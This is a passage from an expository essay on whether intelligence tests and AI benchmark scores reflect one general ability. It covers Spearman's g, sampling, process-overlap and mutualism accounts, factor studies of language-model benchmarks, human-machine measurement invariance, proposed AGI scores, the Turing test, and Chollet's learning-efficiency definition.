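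Spearman attributed the correlations to "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". Most of the later dispute is about whether they come from one function or a group of them.

### How a general factor comes out of a table

Factor analysis explains many correlated scores by a few unobserved variables. Principal component analysis, a close relative that is easier to follow, first rescales every test so that its variance, a measure of how widely people's scores spread, is 1. Six tests then have a total variance of 6. The method next finds the weighted sum of the six scores that varies most from person to person, with the squared weights adding up to 1. For Spearman's table, the variance of this sum is about 4.1, or 68% of the total. Six unrelated measures would give 1, or 17%, and six copies of the same measure would give 6. Factor analysis differs mainly in setting aside the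 part of each score that no other test shares.

The general factor, g, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021, *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*). In a typical study, 1,091 people in Scotland took ten tests of memory, reasoning and speed at about age 70, and the first factor accounted for 43% of the variance (4.29 out of 10) (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015, *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*).

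When all the tests in a battery correlate positively with one another, a pattern called the positive manifold, the first principal component of the correlations must give every test a positive weight. This is a theorem about matrices, so finding a general factor adds no information beyond the positive correlations themselves, except the factor's size.

### A summary or a cause

*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a factor that causes measurements to move together from one that only summarises them. A factor analysis of readings from several mediocre thermometers in many different places will recover temperature, a real quantity that makes the readings rise and fall together. An economic index also summarises numbers that move together, but it doesn't cause them to move. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer,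 2026) calls the summary psychometric g and the cause psychological g. The common-capacity hypothesis requires psychological g to exist.

Psychometric g is a dependable measurement. It predicts educational attainment, job performance and health, and Krakauer cites work in which g factors from independently constructed sets of tests correlated above 0.95. But an index can be just as dependable, since two broad share indexes built from different companies also rise and fall together. Researchers have proposed many underlying causes of g, including processing speed, working memory, control of attention and mitochondrial function, but van der Maas and colleagues complain that a century of research has produced no consensus on any of them.

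Explaining why people differ is also separate from explaining how a mind works. Differences in practice may explain why some people play chess better than others, but they explain almost nothing about how anyone plays chess. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* (2019) describes how *g* theory interprets a statistic about differences between people as an ability inside each person. That interpretation moves from the first kind of explanation to the second.

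For a similar reason, the positive manifold doesn't rule out the trade-offs between abilities that Gopnik described. Households that spend more on housing may also spend more on cars because they are richer, even though money spent on one can't be spent on the other.

### The hierarchy of abilities

Spearman had already found that one factor did not fully explain the correlations between tests. About a quarter of what two Latin exam papers had in common was not shared with two French papers. Later researchers found many such clusters of related tests, and John Carroll, who surveyed the factor-analytic studies, arranged them in a hierarchy. The resulting Cattell-Horn-Carroll model has narrow abilities at the bottom, broad abilities in the middle and g at the top. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning, which people use on problems that need little learned knowledge, and crystallised knowledge,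 such as vocabulary. The broad abilities correlate with one another, and g summarises those correlations.

Realists and pluralists can both accept this model, because it has a single factor at the top and distinct abilities below it. Conway and colleagues call it an excellent model of how abilities correlate but deny that it is a psychological theory, although many psychologists treat it as one. The model does not describe what happens in someone's head during a test.

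### Three ways to get the correlations without a single cause

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson argued that the positive manifold can arise without a general ability. He supposed that the mind contains many elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a sample of them.

Suppose 100 elements vary independently from person to person. Two tests each draw 50 of them at random, and a person's score on each test is the sum of their strengths on its 50 elements. On average, the tests will share 25 elements. For tests of equal size, the correlation is the number of shared elements divided by the number in each test, so here it is about 25/50, or 0.5. More generally, if two tests draw fractions p and q of the elements, they correlate at about √(pq).

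The first component of ten such tests would account for about 55% of the variance, well within the range that psychologists find in people. But nobody in this example has a general ability, because strength in one element is independent of strength in any other.

Thomson's model has weaknesses. He never specified what the bonds were, and random sampling doesn't explain why verbal tests cluster apart from spatial ones. Critics have also pointed out that some very narrow tests depend heavily on g, and that repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards often correlate only modestly, even though the tasks obviously overlap. Van der Maas and colleagues aren't sure that these observations are robust.

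Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, replaces the unnamed bonds with psychological processes. Some are specific to one kind of material, such as verbal or spatial material. Others control attention in general, for instance by keeping a goal in mind or holding back a habitual response. Many tests use the attention processes, while fewer use any particular verbal or spatial process, which explains why the broad abilities are distinct but still correlated.

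The theory includes a formula for the probability that a person answers an item correctly. A strong process can make up for a weak one in the same field, but the probabilities for different fields are multiplied together. Someone with a 0.9 chance of managing the spatial part of a puzzle and a 0.5 chance of managing the attention part will solve it 45% of the time, and perfect spatial ability would raise this only to 50%. Poor control of attention therefore limits performance on all kinds of tests.

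Conway and colleagues argue that no single process is necessary for every item and that g is therefore not an ability. In practice, though, a few attention processes that most tests need are close to a single ability that all tests need. The two accounts predict different results only when something changes one of these processes but not the others, and the theory doesn't yet specify which processes they are.

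A third explanation, mutualism, is that abilities start out unrelated and help one another grow. A bigger vocabulary might help a child reason, for example, and better reasoning might help the child learn words. Van der Maas and colleagues set this out in 2006 with equations borrowed from ecology. The level x of ability i changes over time as

dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ M_ij x_j x_i / K_i, summed over every other ability j

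Here a_i sets the speed of growth, and K_i is the level the ability would reach on its own, which depends on genes and environment. M_ij is how strongly ability j helps ability i. In the basic model the K values are independent, so a person with a high K for one ability is no more likely than anyone else to have a high K for another.

If two abilities help each other equally, they stop growing when x₁ = K₁ + Mx₂ and x₂ = K₂ + Mx₁. When M is 0.25, a person whose limits, K₁ and K₂, are both 10 ends up at 13.3 on both abilities. A person with limits of 14 and 10 ends up at 17.6 and 14.4, so they do better than the first person even on the second ability, where both people have a limit of 10. Across many people whose two limits vary independently and by the same amount, the abilities would correlate at 0.47.

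Van der Maas and colleagues proved that a mutualism model with equal interactions implies exactly the same correlations as a one-factor model in which every test depends equally on g. In that case, researchers could not tell the two models apart by testing at a single age, however many tests they gave. Testing at several ages might distinguish them, because mutualism suggests that correlations should strengthen as children grow. The psychologist Gilles Gignac argues against mutualism on the grounds that the general factor is stable from about age three. Van der Maas and a colleague dispute his premise, and studies of whether the correlations grow have given mixed results.

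### Training one ability and testing the others

Training studies try to improve one ability and then measure whether others change. Psychologists call improvement on closely related tasks near transfer and improvement on loosely related tasks far transfer. Many of these studies train working memory, the ability to hold and update information in mind for a short time, because it correlates strongly with fluid reasoning. If the training improves a capacity that both depend on, reasoning scores should rise.

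Gains from working-memory training don't seem to carry over to broader abilities. A meta-analysis of 87 studies, summarised in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (2023), found gains of about 0.8 standard deviations on the trained tasks or very similar ones, and about 0.3 on other working-memory tests. Gains on tests of verbal and nonverbal ability, reading comprehension and arithmetic averaged less than 0.1.

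Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, combined 14 meta-analyses covering 332 samples and 21,968 people. The studies tested working-memory training, video games, music lessons, chess and games that involve physical exercise. Far transfer averaged 0.12 standard deviations before corrections. Gobet and Sala then corrected for publication bias and kept only studies with an active control group, whose members do another activity so that both groups have similar reasons to expect improvement. The average fell to 0.00, and results for each kind of training ranged from −0.03 to 0.02. The chess result is the least secure because only three chess samples had an active control group.

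Even near transfer, in which training on one task improves performance on similar tasks, can fail. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* (2017) describes a randomised trial in which six weeks of online training improved performance on the training tasks but had no convincing effect on other working-memory tests.

These results count against commercial brain training, but they are weaker evidence about g than they might seem. Practice may improve a person's skill at one task without improving the common ability, in which case scores on other tasks would not rise. The common-capacity hypothesis predicts far transfer only from training that improves the common capacity, and ten hours of practice on a memory game may never do that. A defender of process overlap theory can make the same argument about attention processes. Both replies are reasonable, but each gives up a prediction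 that could have shown the theory to be wrong.

### Does schooling raise g?

School lasts much longer than any laboratory training course, and it raises IQ scores. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 142 estimates from 42 datasets with 615,812 participants. The average gain was between 1 and 5 IQ points for each additional year of education, depending on the type of study.

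The largest estimate, 5.23 points, comes from studies that compare children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school, who are almost the same age but have had different amounts of schooling. Studies of changes in schooling laws produced an estimate of 2.06 points. In the 1960s, for example, Norway added two years of compulsory schooling at different times in different municipalities, and the affected men later gained about 3.7 points on military tests per extra year of schooling. The smallest estimate, 1.20 points, comes from studies of people who took a test before and after their education diverged. This design is weaker because the first test measures ability imperfectly, so people who went on to study longer may already have been more able than their scores suggested. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024) applies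 this objection to the claimed benefits of higher education.

In *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022) studied 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and found that schooling improved working memory, crystallised knowledge and fluid reasoning. An improvement in a common ability would produce broad gains like these, but schools also teach many things at once, and separate gains would look much the same.

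Ritchie, Bates and Deary tried to separate these possibilities with their ten tests. Most of their participants had taken an intelligence test at age 11, in a 1947 survey of Scottish schoolchildren, so the researchers could allow for earlier ability. If education had raised g, people with more schooling should have gained on all ten tests, with the largest gains on the tests that depend most on g. They compared this model with one in which education affected both g and some separate skills, and another in which it affected only separate skills.

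The model with only separate skills fitted best, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. Education was most strongly linked to memory for stories and had no detectable direct link to three tests of holding digits, letters or positions in mind. The result suggests that IQ scores can rise without any rise in g, but it comes from one group of older people in one country, whose years of schooling were not randomly assigned. Spearman also thought that education normally had little if any influence on g.

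### Watching abilities develop

Mutualism predicts that among people who reason equally well, those with larger vocabularies will improve more in reasoning. It also predicts that among people with equal vocabularies, those who reason better will gain more vocabulary. A simple g model has no such cross-effects. Researchers can test for them without a training course.

Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later (*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, 2017). They compared mutualism with a g model and with investment theory, the theory that fluid reasoning helps people acquire knowledge but knowledge doesn't improve fluid reasoning. Mutualism fitted far better, scoring 0.13 on a measure of mismatch between model and data, against 26.3 for investment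 theory and 30.1 for the g model.

Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, repeated the analysis with 227 children aged 6 to 8. The mutualism model again fit best, and the cross-effects were stronger than in the older group, as the first study had predicted. To check whether their method favoured mutualism, the researchers also simulated 1,000 sets of data from a g model, and the method picked the g model for 999 of them. *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children* (2022) reports a replication with children aged 7 to 13, including some with language disorders, using a different reasoning test.

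The main objection, raised in *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate* (2023), is that the cross-effects in the 2017 study may be a statistical artefact. Suppose two teenagers have the same reasoning score, but one has a much larger vocabulary. Because the two abilities correlate, the one with the larger vocabulary probably reasons better and underperformed on the first test. That teenager's reasoning score will tend to rise more on the retest, even if vocabulary has no effect on reasoning.

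The simulations don't fully address this, because they generated data from a single g, while the artefact requires only two correlated abilities and imperfect tests. In the study of young children, Kievit and colleagues did allow for imperfect tests, using published reliability figures. But those figures measure a test's consistency within one sitting, so they don't account for children scoring lower on a bad day.

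Mutualism also has to be consistent with the training results. In the 2017 sample, the standardised effects of vocabulary and reasoning on growth in each other were about 0.16 and 0.20. On a rough calculation, a course that raised vocabulary by 0.3 standard deviations would raise reasoning by no more than about 0.06. Most single trials would not detect an effect that small, but the pooled average of zero makes a larger effect unlikely.

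### Brain damage and other species

Brain damage provides another way to test the rival accounts. Damage to a common cause should lower performance on every test, and most on the tests that depend most on g. Alexandra Woolgar, John Duncan and colleagues have used lesion studies to link fluid reasoning to a network of frontal and parietal regions. This fits a common ability, but it fits process overlap theory equally well if the network carries out several attention processes. Patients can also have very specific impairments, which van der Maas and colleagues list among the objections to sampling theory. But g theory can explain these impairments because it also allows for specific abilities. To distinguish between the accounts, researchers would need patients who had lost one attention process and kept the others.

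General factors also appear in other animals. Krakauer cites evidence of one in mice from Louis Matzel and colleagues (2003), and a 2017 review by Judith Burkart and colleagues that extends the debate over what causes correlations between abilities to many species. A general factor in mice can't come from school, language or familiarity with exams, so none of these is necessary for a positive manifold. The mouse evidence does little to separate the other explanations, because different tasks could draw on the same learning processes in mice, as sampling proposes, and their abilities could help one another develop, as mutualism proposes.

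### Why more correlations won't settle it

As with AI benchmarks, more correlations among test scores would do little to explain why the scores correlate, because a common ability, overlapping processes and abilities that strengthen one another can all produce this pattern. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one process in a randomly chosen group, confirming that the process itself has changed, and then measuring performance on tasks that use it and tasks that don't. The studies of people don't meet all these conditions. Laboratory training may improve only skill at the training task, schooling changes many abilities at once, and brain damage isn't randomly assigned.

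## Do AI test scores reveal one general ability?

Researchers have repeated Spearman's analysis with AI models instead of schoolboys, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test, to see how many factors are needed to explain the scores. The models' scores on different benchmarks are positively correlated, as people's scores on different tests are, and a general factor usually explains more of the variation among models than among people. Its cause is as uncertain as the cause of g, for similar reasons.

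### What the factor studies found

The early studies disagreed even on the number of factors. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues reported three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. A year later, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported a single general factor in a sample twenty times as large, but they declined to call it intelligence. According to Krakauer, they thought it resembled crystallised knowledge, found little sign of fluid reasoning, and proposed calling it "artificial general achievement".

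*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used scores from the website Artificial Analysis and found that all ten of its benchmarks depended strongly on one factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) and *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) both used the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. Their samples probably overlap, so the two studies are not independent.

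| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 benchmarks | One general factor with about 66% of the variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | One factor with 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 tasks | Mean correlation of 0.64, five factors |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 models, 6 benchmarks | A general factor plus one for each benchmark |
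| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | First component with 90% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores on benchmarks from 2023 onwards | First component with about half |

Sample size explains part of the disagreement. Several of these researchers decided how many factors to keep by using parallel analysis, which generates random tables of the same shape as the real one and keeps only the factors larger than chance would produce. Chance factors are small when there are thousands of models, so even a weak real factor passes, but with 19 models they are large enough that only a very strong one can. A one-factor result from a small sample therefore doesn't show that there is only one ability. Finding five factors doesn't rule out a general one either, since every pair of Kearns's tasks correlated positively. The correlations ranged from 0.11, between judging statements about sport and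 working out who is lying, to 0.93, between two tasks that involve looking up attributes in a list.

The size of the first component also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Krakauer's five benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, science and short programs. Epoch AI's set is more varied, with tests of operating a computer, understanding video and running a factory in a computer game, and its first component is much smaller.

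Even so, benchmark scores correlate across subjects. In its separate analysis of benchmark correlations, Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, then compared pairs from the same category with pairs from different ones. The median correlations were 0.68 and 0.79. Epoch AI's text is inconsistent about which median belongs to which group, but the gap is small either way. Models that do well on mathematics benchmarks also seem to do well on coding ones.

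### Two explanations that predict the same scores

If the common-capacity hypothesis is true of models, we live in what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, where a developer can only raise one underlying ability. In the "contingent" world, a developer has to work on each ability separately, and does so because customers want models that can do many things. The history of AI has examples that resemble each world. The program AlphaGo outplayed the best human Go players but could do nothing else, while language models trained on ordinary web text overtook specialised programs at many language tasks at once.

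Some arithmetic shows why scores alone can't tell these worlds apart. Suppose that chemistry and programming are unrelated skills, so that work on one does nothing for the other. Each developer has a budget, B, and spends it equally on both. A model's scores are

chemistry = B + e₁

programming = B + e₂

where e₁ and e₂ are independent and stand for luck and everything else specific to each skill. Let B have a variance of 4 across developers, and e₁ and e₂ a variance of 1 each. Each score then has a variance of 5, of which the two scores share 4, so they correlate at 4/5, or 0.8. For two tests with correlation r, the first principal component takes (1 + r)/2 of the variance, which here is 90%. Ten unrelated skills built the same way would give a first component of 82%.

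An analyst would report a very large general factor, even though no ability contributes to both scores. If we rename B "general ability", the same equations describe the deep world.

After removing the general component, Epoch AI found a second one, on which models scored high if they were good at long tasks with software tools and bad at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming tasks of this kind, but this didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics, which looks more like the contingent world.

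This evidence is weak, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. Many scores were also missing, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from the five most similar models, which can affect the components. Claudiness is also evidence against only the extreme version of the deep world, in which no developer can give a model a distinctive profile. It is compatible with a common ability that has specialised abilities below it, as in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model.

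Epoch AI considers developers' spending better evidence for the contingent world. Developers pay heavily for specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries, which would be odd if any training produced general ability. But they might buy this data even if each environment also improved performance in other areas.

### Controlling for size and date

If budgets produce the correlations, the correlations should shrink among models with equal budgets. Most budgets are known only to the companies, but a model's number of parameters (its adjustable weights) is a rough substitute. Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve to each task to predict a model's score from its parameter count, then correlated the differences between actual and predicted scores across tasks. The mean correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the correlations between some pairs of tasks became slightly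 negative.

Kearns suspects that the general factors in earlier studies largely reflected model size. The drop supports this to some extent, but it could occur in either world. In the deep world, larger models have more general ability, so controlling for size removes part of that ability. In the contingent world, parameter count measures only part of the budget, since developers also spend money on data, computing time and staff. Suppose size accounted for half of the variance in budget in the chemistry and programming example. The two unrelated skills would still correlate at 2/3 after controlling for size, so a remaining correlation of 0.48 does not prove a common ability.

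Kearns also proposes a model of the scores in which an AI system's size influences its abilities, and its abilities influence its scores. A conventional factor analysis of the same data found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. The new model splits this factor into two, which account for 41% and 36%, and several smaller ones. Kearns attributes the improvement to separating size from ability. But the new model also assumes an S-shaped relation between ability and score, and a version that kept this assumption but left out size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. So the S-shape seems to have split the dominant factor. The factors in these models can also correlate with one another, in which case a general factor could still explain the correlations.

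Release date is a second confound. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so any two benchmarks that span several years will rank models alike. Epoch AI's example is METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task models can complete and cover models from 2019 to 2025. To remove the effect of date, Krakauer fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and analysed only the deviations. Date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in individual benchmarks, but removing it reduced the first component's share of the variance only from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations remained positive.

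This rules out the simplest version of the objection. Some models are better across the range of tests than others released at the same time. But developers who release models in the same month can have very different budgets, and adjusting for a linear trend over time doesn't remove those differences.

Training data can also produce correlations between test scores without a common ability. Developers draw on much of the same internet text, which covers law, chemistry and programming. A model trained on more of it will do better on tests of each subject, even if learning one never helps with another. Models differ in how much text they are trained on and how carefully their developers filter it, which can explain why some do better than others.

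Hardy and colleagues tried to separate several of these influences at once. They compared six possible structures using answers to individual questions, and preferred one in which each answer depends on a general factor and a factor specific to its benchmark. The general factor rose with parameter count consistently across contributors to the leaderboard. Most of the benchmark-specific factors hardly changed with size. One exception was MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, where larger models gained more than the general factor predicted.

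Models set up to take instructions in a chat format scored higher on the factor for following instructions but lower on the one for MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Hardy and colleagues suggest that this could be a cognitive trade-off, which Gopnik's version of the separate-abilities hypothesis predicts. However, the loss on MuSR was much less consistent than the gain on following instructions. Contributors also chose how to train their models, so other differences between the models could explain the results.

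A sample of 4,000 models also provides less evidence than its size suggests, because many entries on the leaderboard are retrained, merged or compressed copies of a small number of base models. Hardy and colleagues adjust for this, but smaller studies often can't. Hardy and colleagues also found that their more flexible structures still fitted well after they shuffled the questions randomly among the benchmarks, so benchmark names are evidently a poor guide to which questions belong together.

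The ADeLe Team, which has proposed a different way of evaluating models, raises the more basic objection that factor analysis detects only abilities that vary within the sample. Every leading language model can write a grammatical sentence, so that ability cannot appear as a factor. Neither can an ability that every model lacks. Human abilities are stable enough for psychologists to compare studies across decades, but each new generation of models changes which abilities vary. The number of factors therefore depends partly on which models existed when someone ran the analysis.

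### Has the general factor started to shrink?

Krakauer argues that the general factor of AI models rose and then fell. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. That share fell to 80% among models from the next six months and 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. The last period began when developers introduced reasoning models, which generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Krakauer suggests that models had improved in lockstep until then and that developers were beginning to specialise.

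The three groups contain only 8, 7 and 4 models, so chance alone can produce a large first component. Krakauer tested the middle group by shuffling each benchmark's scores at random among the seven models, which destroys any real relation between benchmarks. The first component was still 64% or more in one shuffle out of twenty. With four models, chance components are even larger. The figure of 64% is therefore hardly distinguishable from no general factor, and it can't establish a decline. Krakauer says that this last result is only descriptive.

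He puts more weight on a comparison with five benchmarks, where the first component fell from 92% to 77% between two groups of seven models. He calls this a real divergence between models. Seven is still a very small number, and the fall could simply reflect higher scores. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two groups, and models near the top of a test have less room to differ. In the budget example, suppose the variance of B falls from 4 to 1 because developers have become more alike, and nothing else changes. The correlation then falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and the first component of four such tests falls from 85% to about 63%, even though the skills are related exactly as before.

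Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores of all 19 models. Seven of the ten correlations that remained were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he interprets such negative correlations as trade-offs hidden beneath the general factor. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so what remains of a model's five scores must add up to about zero. If one remainder is positive, others must be negative. Five quantities with equal variance that always sum to zero have an average correlation of exactly −1/4.

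The average of −0.24 is therefore not evidence of trade-offs. After the subtraction, competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic with writing short programs (0.53). These correlations would fit a hierarchy of abilities like the human one, but 19 models are too few to establish it.

### Rating the problems instead of the models

ADeLe, short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels", avoids factor analysis by defining the abilities in advance. Its developers chose 18, including attention, comprehension, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge of different sciences. For each ability, experts helped to write a rubric that describes what a problem at each level requires. Evaluators use the rubrics to rate every problem in a benchmark, then plot how often a model succeeds at each level. A model's level for an ability depends on where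 its success rate drops. Evaluators predict whether the model will solve a new problem by comparing its levels with the levels the problem demands.

The ADeLe Team tested this on 15 models. They measured accuracy as the chance that the method predicts a higher success rate for a problem the model solved than for one it failed. Guessing would score 0.5. The method scored between 0.73 and 0.85 on kinds of tasks that the team had not used to build the predictions. They also compared what 14 benchmarks are supposed to measure with what their problems require. The best match was 40%, and nine benchmarks scored 0%, including sets of questions from the American college and law school admission tests.

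Rating the problems helps because a problem's rating doesn't change when a company releases a new model. It also makes a claim such as "AI can't reason" testable, since someone can check at which level of reasoning demand a particular model starts to fail. But good predictions don't show that the 18 abilities are separate causes, because the profile would still predict well if they all depended on one thing. The ADeLe Team says that the initial choice of abilities matters little if the predictions work. The team also developed the method it was testing, and the newest model it tested was OpenAI's o1, from 2024.

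Comparing models with people raises problems that don't arise when comparing models with each other. Most people score very well on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. A single number can't rank people above models on one test and below them on the other. Epoch AI publishes an index that combines 39 benchmarks into one number, but a 2026 extension used four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long tasks with tools, and older question-and-answer tests. The extension treats human groups, from average adults to committees of experts, as additional models.

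The four axes depend partly on assumptions. Only 6% of the table's cells had scores, and repeated runs produced different axes until the analysts assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at every skill and that new models usually improve on their predecessors. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The opposite rankings on ARC-AGI and GPQA don't depend on the axes or these assumptions. One dimension may describe models fairly well because companies build them in similar ways, but fail when the comparison includes a different kind of test-taker.

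### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

Psychologists face a similar difficulty when they compare two groups of people. Suppose that native speakers of English and people who are still learning it take an arithmetic test with word problems. A learner may be just as good at arithmetic and still score lower, because for learners the test also measures English. A test has measurement invariance if test-takers with the same underlying ability have the same chances of each score, whichever group they belong to. In the usual factor model,

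score = a + b × ability + noise

and invariance requires a and b to be the same in both groups. If b differs, the same gain in ability changes scores by different amounts. If a differs, equally able test-takers get different scores on average.

Finding a general factor in both people and models doesn't establish invariance, since the two factors may be different things. To test for it, researchers need to give both groups the same questions and compare the patterns of right and wrong answers. If a test measures one ability in the same way in both groups, the questions that are hard for people should also be hard for models.

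Haznitrama and colleagues made a small comparison of this kind by adapting three tests that psychologists use on people and giving them to ten models from 2025. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker works out the rule behind a grid of patterns and fills in the missing piece. In the spatial working-memory test, the test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that are no use. In the Wisconsin card-sorting test, the test-taker matches cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. Eleven people took the memory and card tests, and nine took a text version of Raven's.

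Across the three tests, models tended to do better with text than with pictures, but people showed the opposite pattern on Raven's. They got about 81% of the picture version right, according to the earlier study that introduced it, but only 43% or 44% of the text version, depending on the answer format. The answer format also changed the ranking of the models. When models had to write the missing piece instead of choosing it from eight options, GPT-5's score rose from 54% to 60.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 56% to 38.5%.

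The memory test is the clearest example of a score meaning different things for people and models. A low score would suggest a poor memory in a person, but in these models it reflected trouble using information they already had. Models keep nothing between turns, so Haznitrama and colleagues gave them the complete record of earlier moves. Remembering those moves is the hard part for people, whose average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98 when they had the record too. Several models still scored close to zero on the hard picture version, even with the record. In one condition, GPT-5 scored 0.63 with pictures alone and 0.99 with an added text description that contained no new information.

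Haznitrama and colleagues then compared which versions of the tests each model and each person found hard. The typical correlation between two people was 0.79. The correlation with people was 0.72 for GPT-5 and 0.79 for Gemini 3 Pro, but near zero or negative for the other eight models. For those eight, the tests fail even a rough check of invariance. The results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro may be an early sign that stronger models fail in more human ways, but two models are too few to show a trend.

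Psychologists regard Raven's matrices as one of the best single measures of g in people. In the same work, however, models' scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with their average scores on standard benchmarks. The picture-version scores correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI, though only six models had both scores. If larger samples confirm these correlations, the general factor in AI benchmarks is not the one Spearman found in people.

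### A human battery as a definition of AGI

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a definition of AGI that assumes human tests do carry over to AI. They defined an AGI as a system with at least the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. The list has ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. A system's AGI score is the average of its results in the ten. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 58%. Both models are old by late 2026, so their scores are more useful for illustrating the method than for judging current AI.

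Under this definition, a very uneven system can get a respectable total. GPT-5 scored 0% for storing long-term memories. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that strength in one domain shouldn't make up for the absence of another, and proposes a score that penalises unevenness. It uses the generalised mean,

M_p = ((s₁^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

where s₁ to s_n are the domain scores. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean. Lower values of p give more weight to the weakest domains. For example, a system with scores of 50 and 50 has a mean of 50 whatever p is. A system with 90 and 10 also has an ordinary average of 50, but its geometric mean is 30 and its harmonic mean is 18. Fourati averages M_p over every p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-5 falls from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4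 from 27% to 7%.

The penalty depends heavily on the value used in place of zero. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. A replacement value ten thousand times larger, which would still be a score of 1% or less, would multiply this by 10^(4/10), or about 2.5, and put GPT-5 at about 40%. No test can determine whether a system's memory should be scored as a millionth or a hundredth. Fourati's external check is also weak. He points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were 10% and 18% in two versions, but percentages on unrelated scales can be close by chance.

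The human data behind the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model don't show how much a missing ability such as memory limits everything else, because almost everyone who takes an intelligence test can form new memories. An AI model that cannot store memories may be able to keep written notes, in which case the missing ability lowers its performance slightly on some tasks and greatly on others. Averaging the domain scores and penalising the weakest one both rest on guesses about how much a missing ability matters. Measuring how models perform real tasks with and without such notes would be more informative than either.

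### The Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed the best-known comparison of people and machines, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with one of each and has to decide which is the person. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported an experiment in which judges held both conversations at once for five minutes. When the researchers instructed GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges chose it as the human 73% of the time. Without that instruction, they chose it well under half the time.

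The instruction gave the model no new knowledge or reasoning ability, so the test was largely measuring style. It is a poor measure of general ability, because GPT-4o did no better on it than ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements back into questions. Judges picked GPT-4o as the human 21% of the time and ELIZA 23% of the time, although ELIZA can't do any of the mathematics, programming or science that GPT-4o can.

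## Tests of how efficiently systems learn unfamiliar tasks

Exams, benchmarks and the Turing test measure what a system can do when it is tested. On Chollet's learning-efficiency view, this is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can make a system more skilled without making it better at learning.

### Buying skill with data and built-in knowledge

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, describes two ways developers can give a program skill at a task. They can build in knowledge of the task, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or they can supply more training data. As an extreme example of the second, he describes a program that stores a huge number of situations with a good response to each, and treats any new situation like the most similar stored one. With unlimited data, this program could master any video game, but it could deal with hardly anything it hadn't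 seen.

Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well can probably learn many other things too. That inference fails for a program like Deep Blue, so Chollet concludes that skill at a task shows intelligence only if the task is to learn a broad range of new skills.

He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a scope of tasks, relative to its priors, its experience and how difficult the tasks are to generalise to. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion reduces to this, but accepts that learning efficiently is one manifestation of intelligence. When each task has a required level of skill, Chollet's formula is:

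I = average over every task in the scope of [ω × θ × Σ prob(C) × GD / (P + E)], where the sum covers every curriculum C that brings the system up to the required skill

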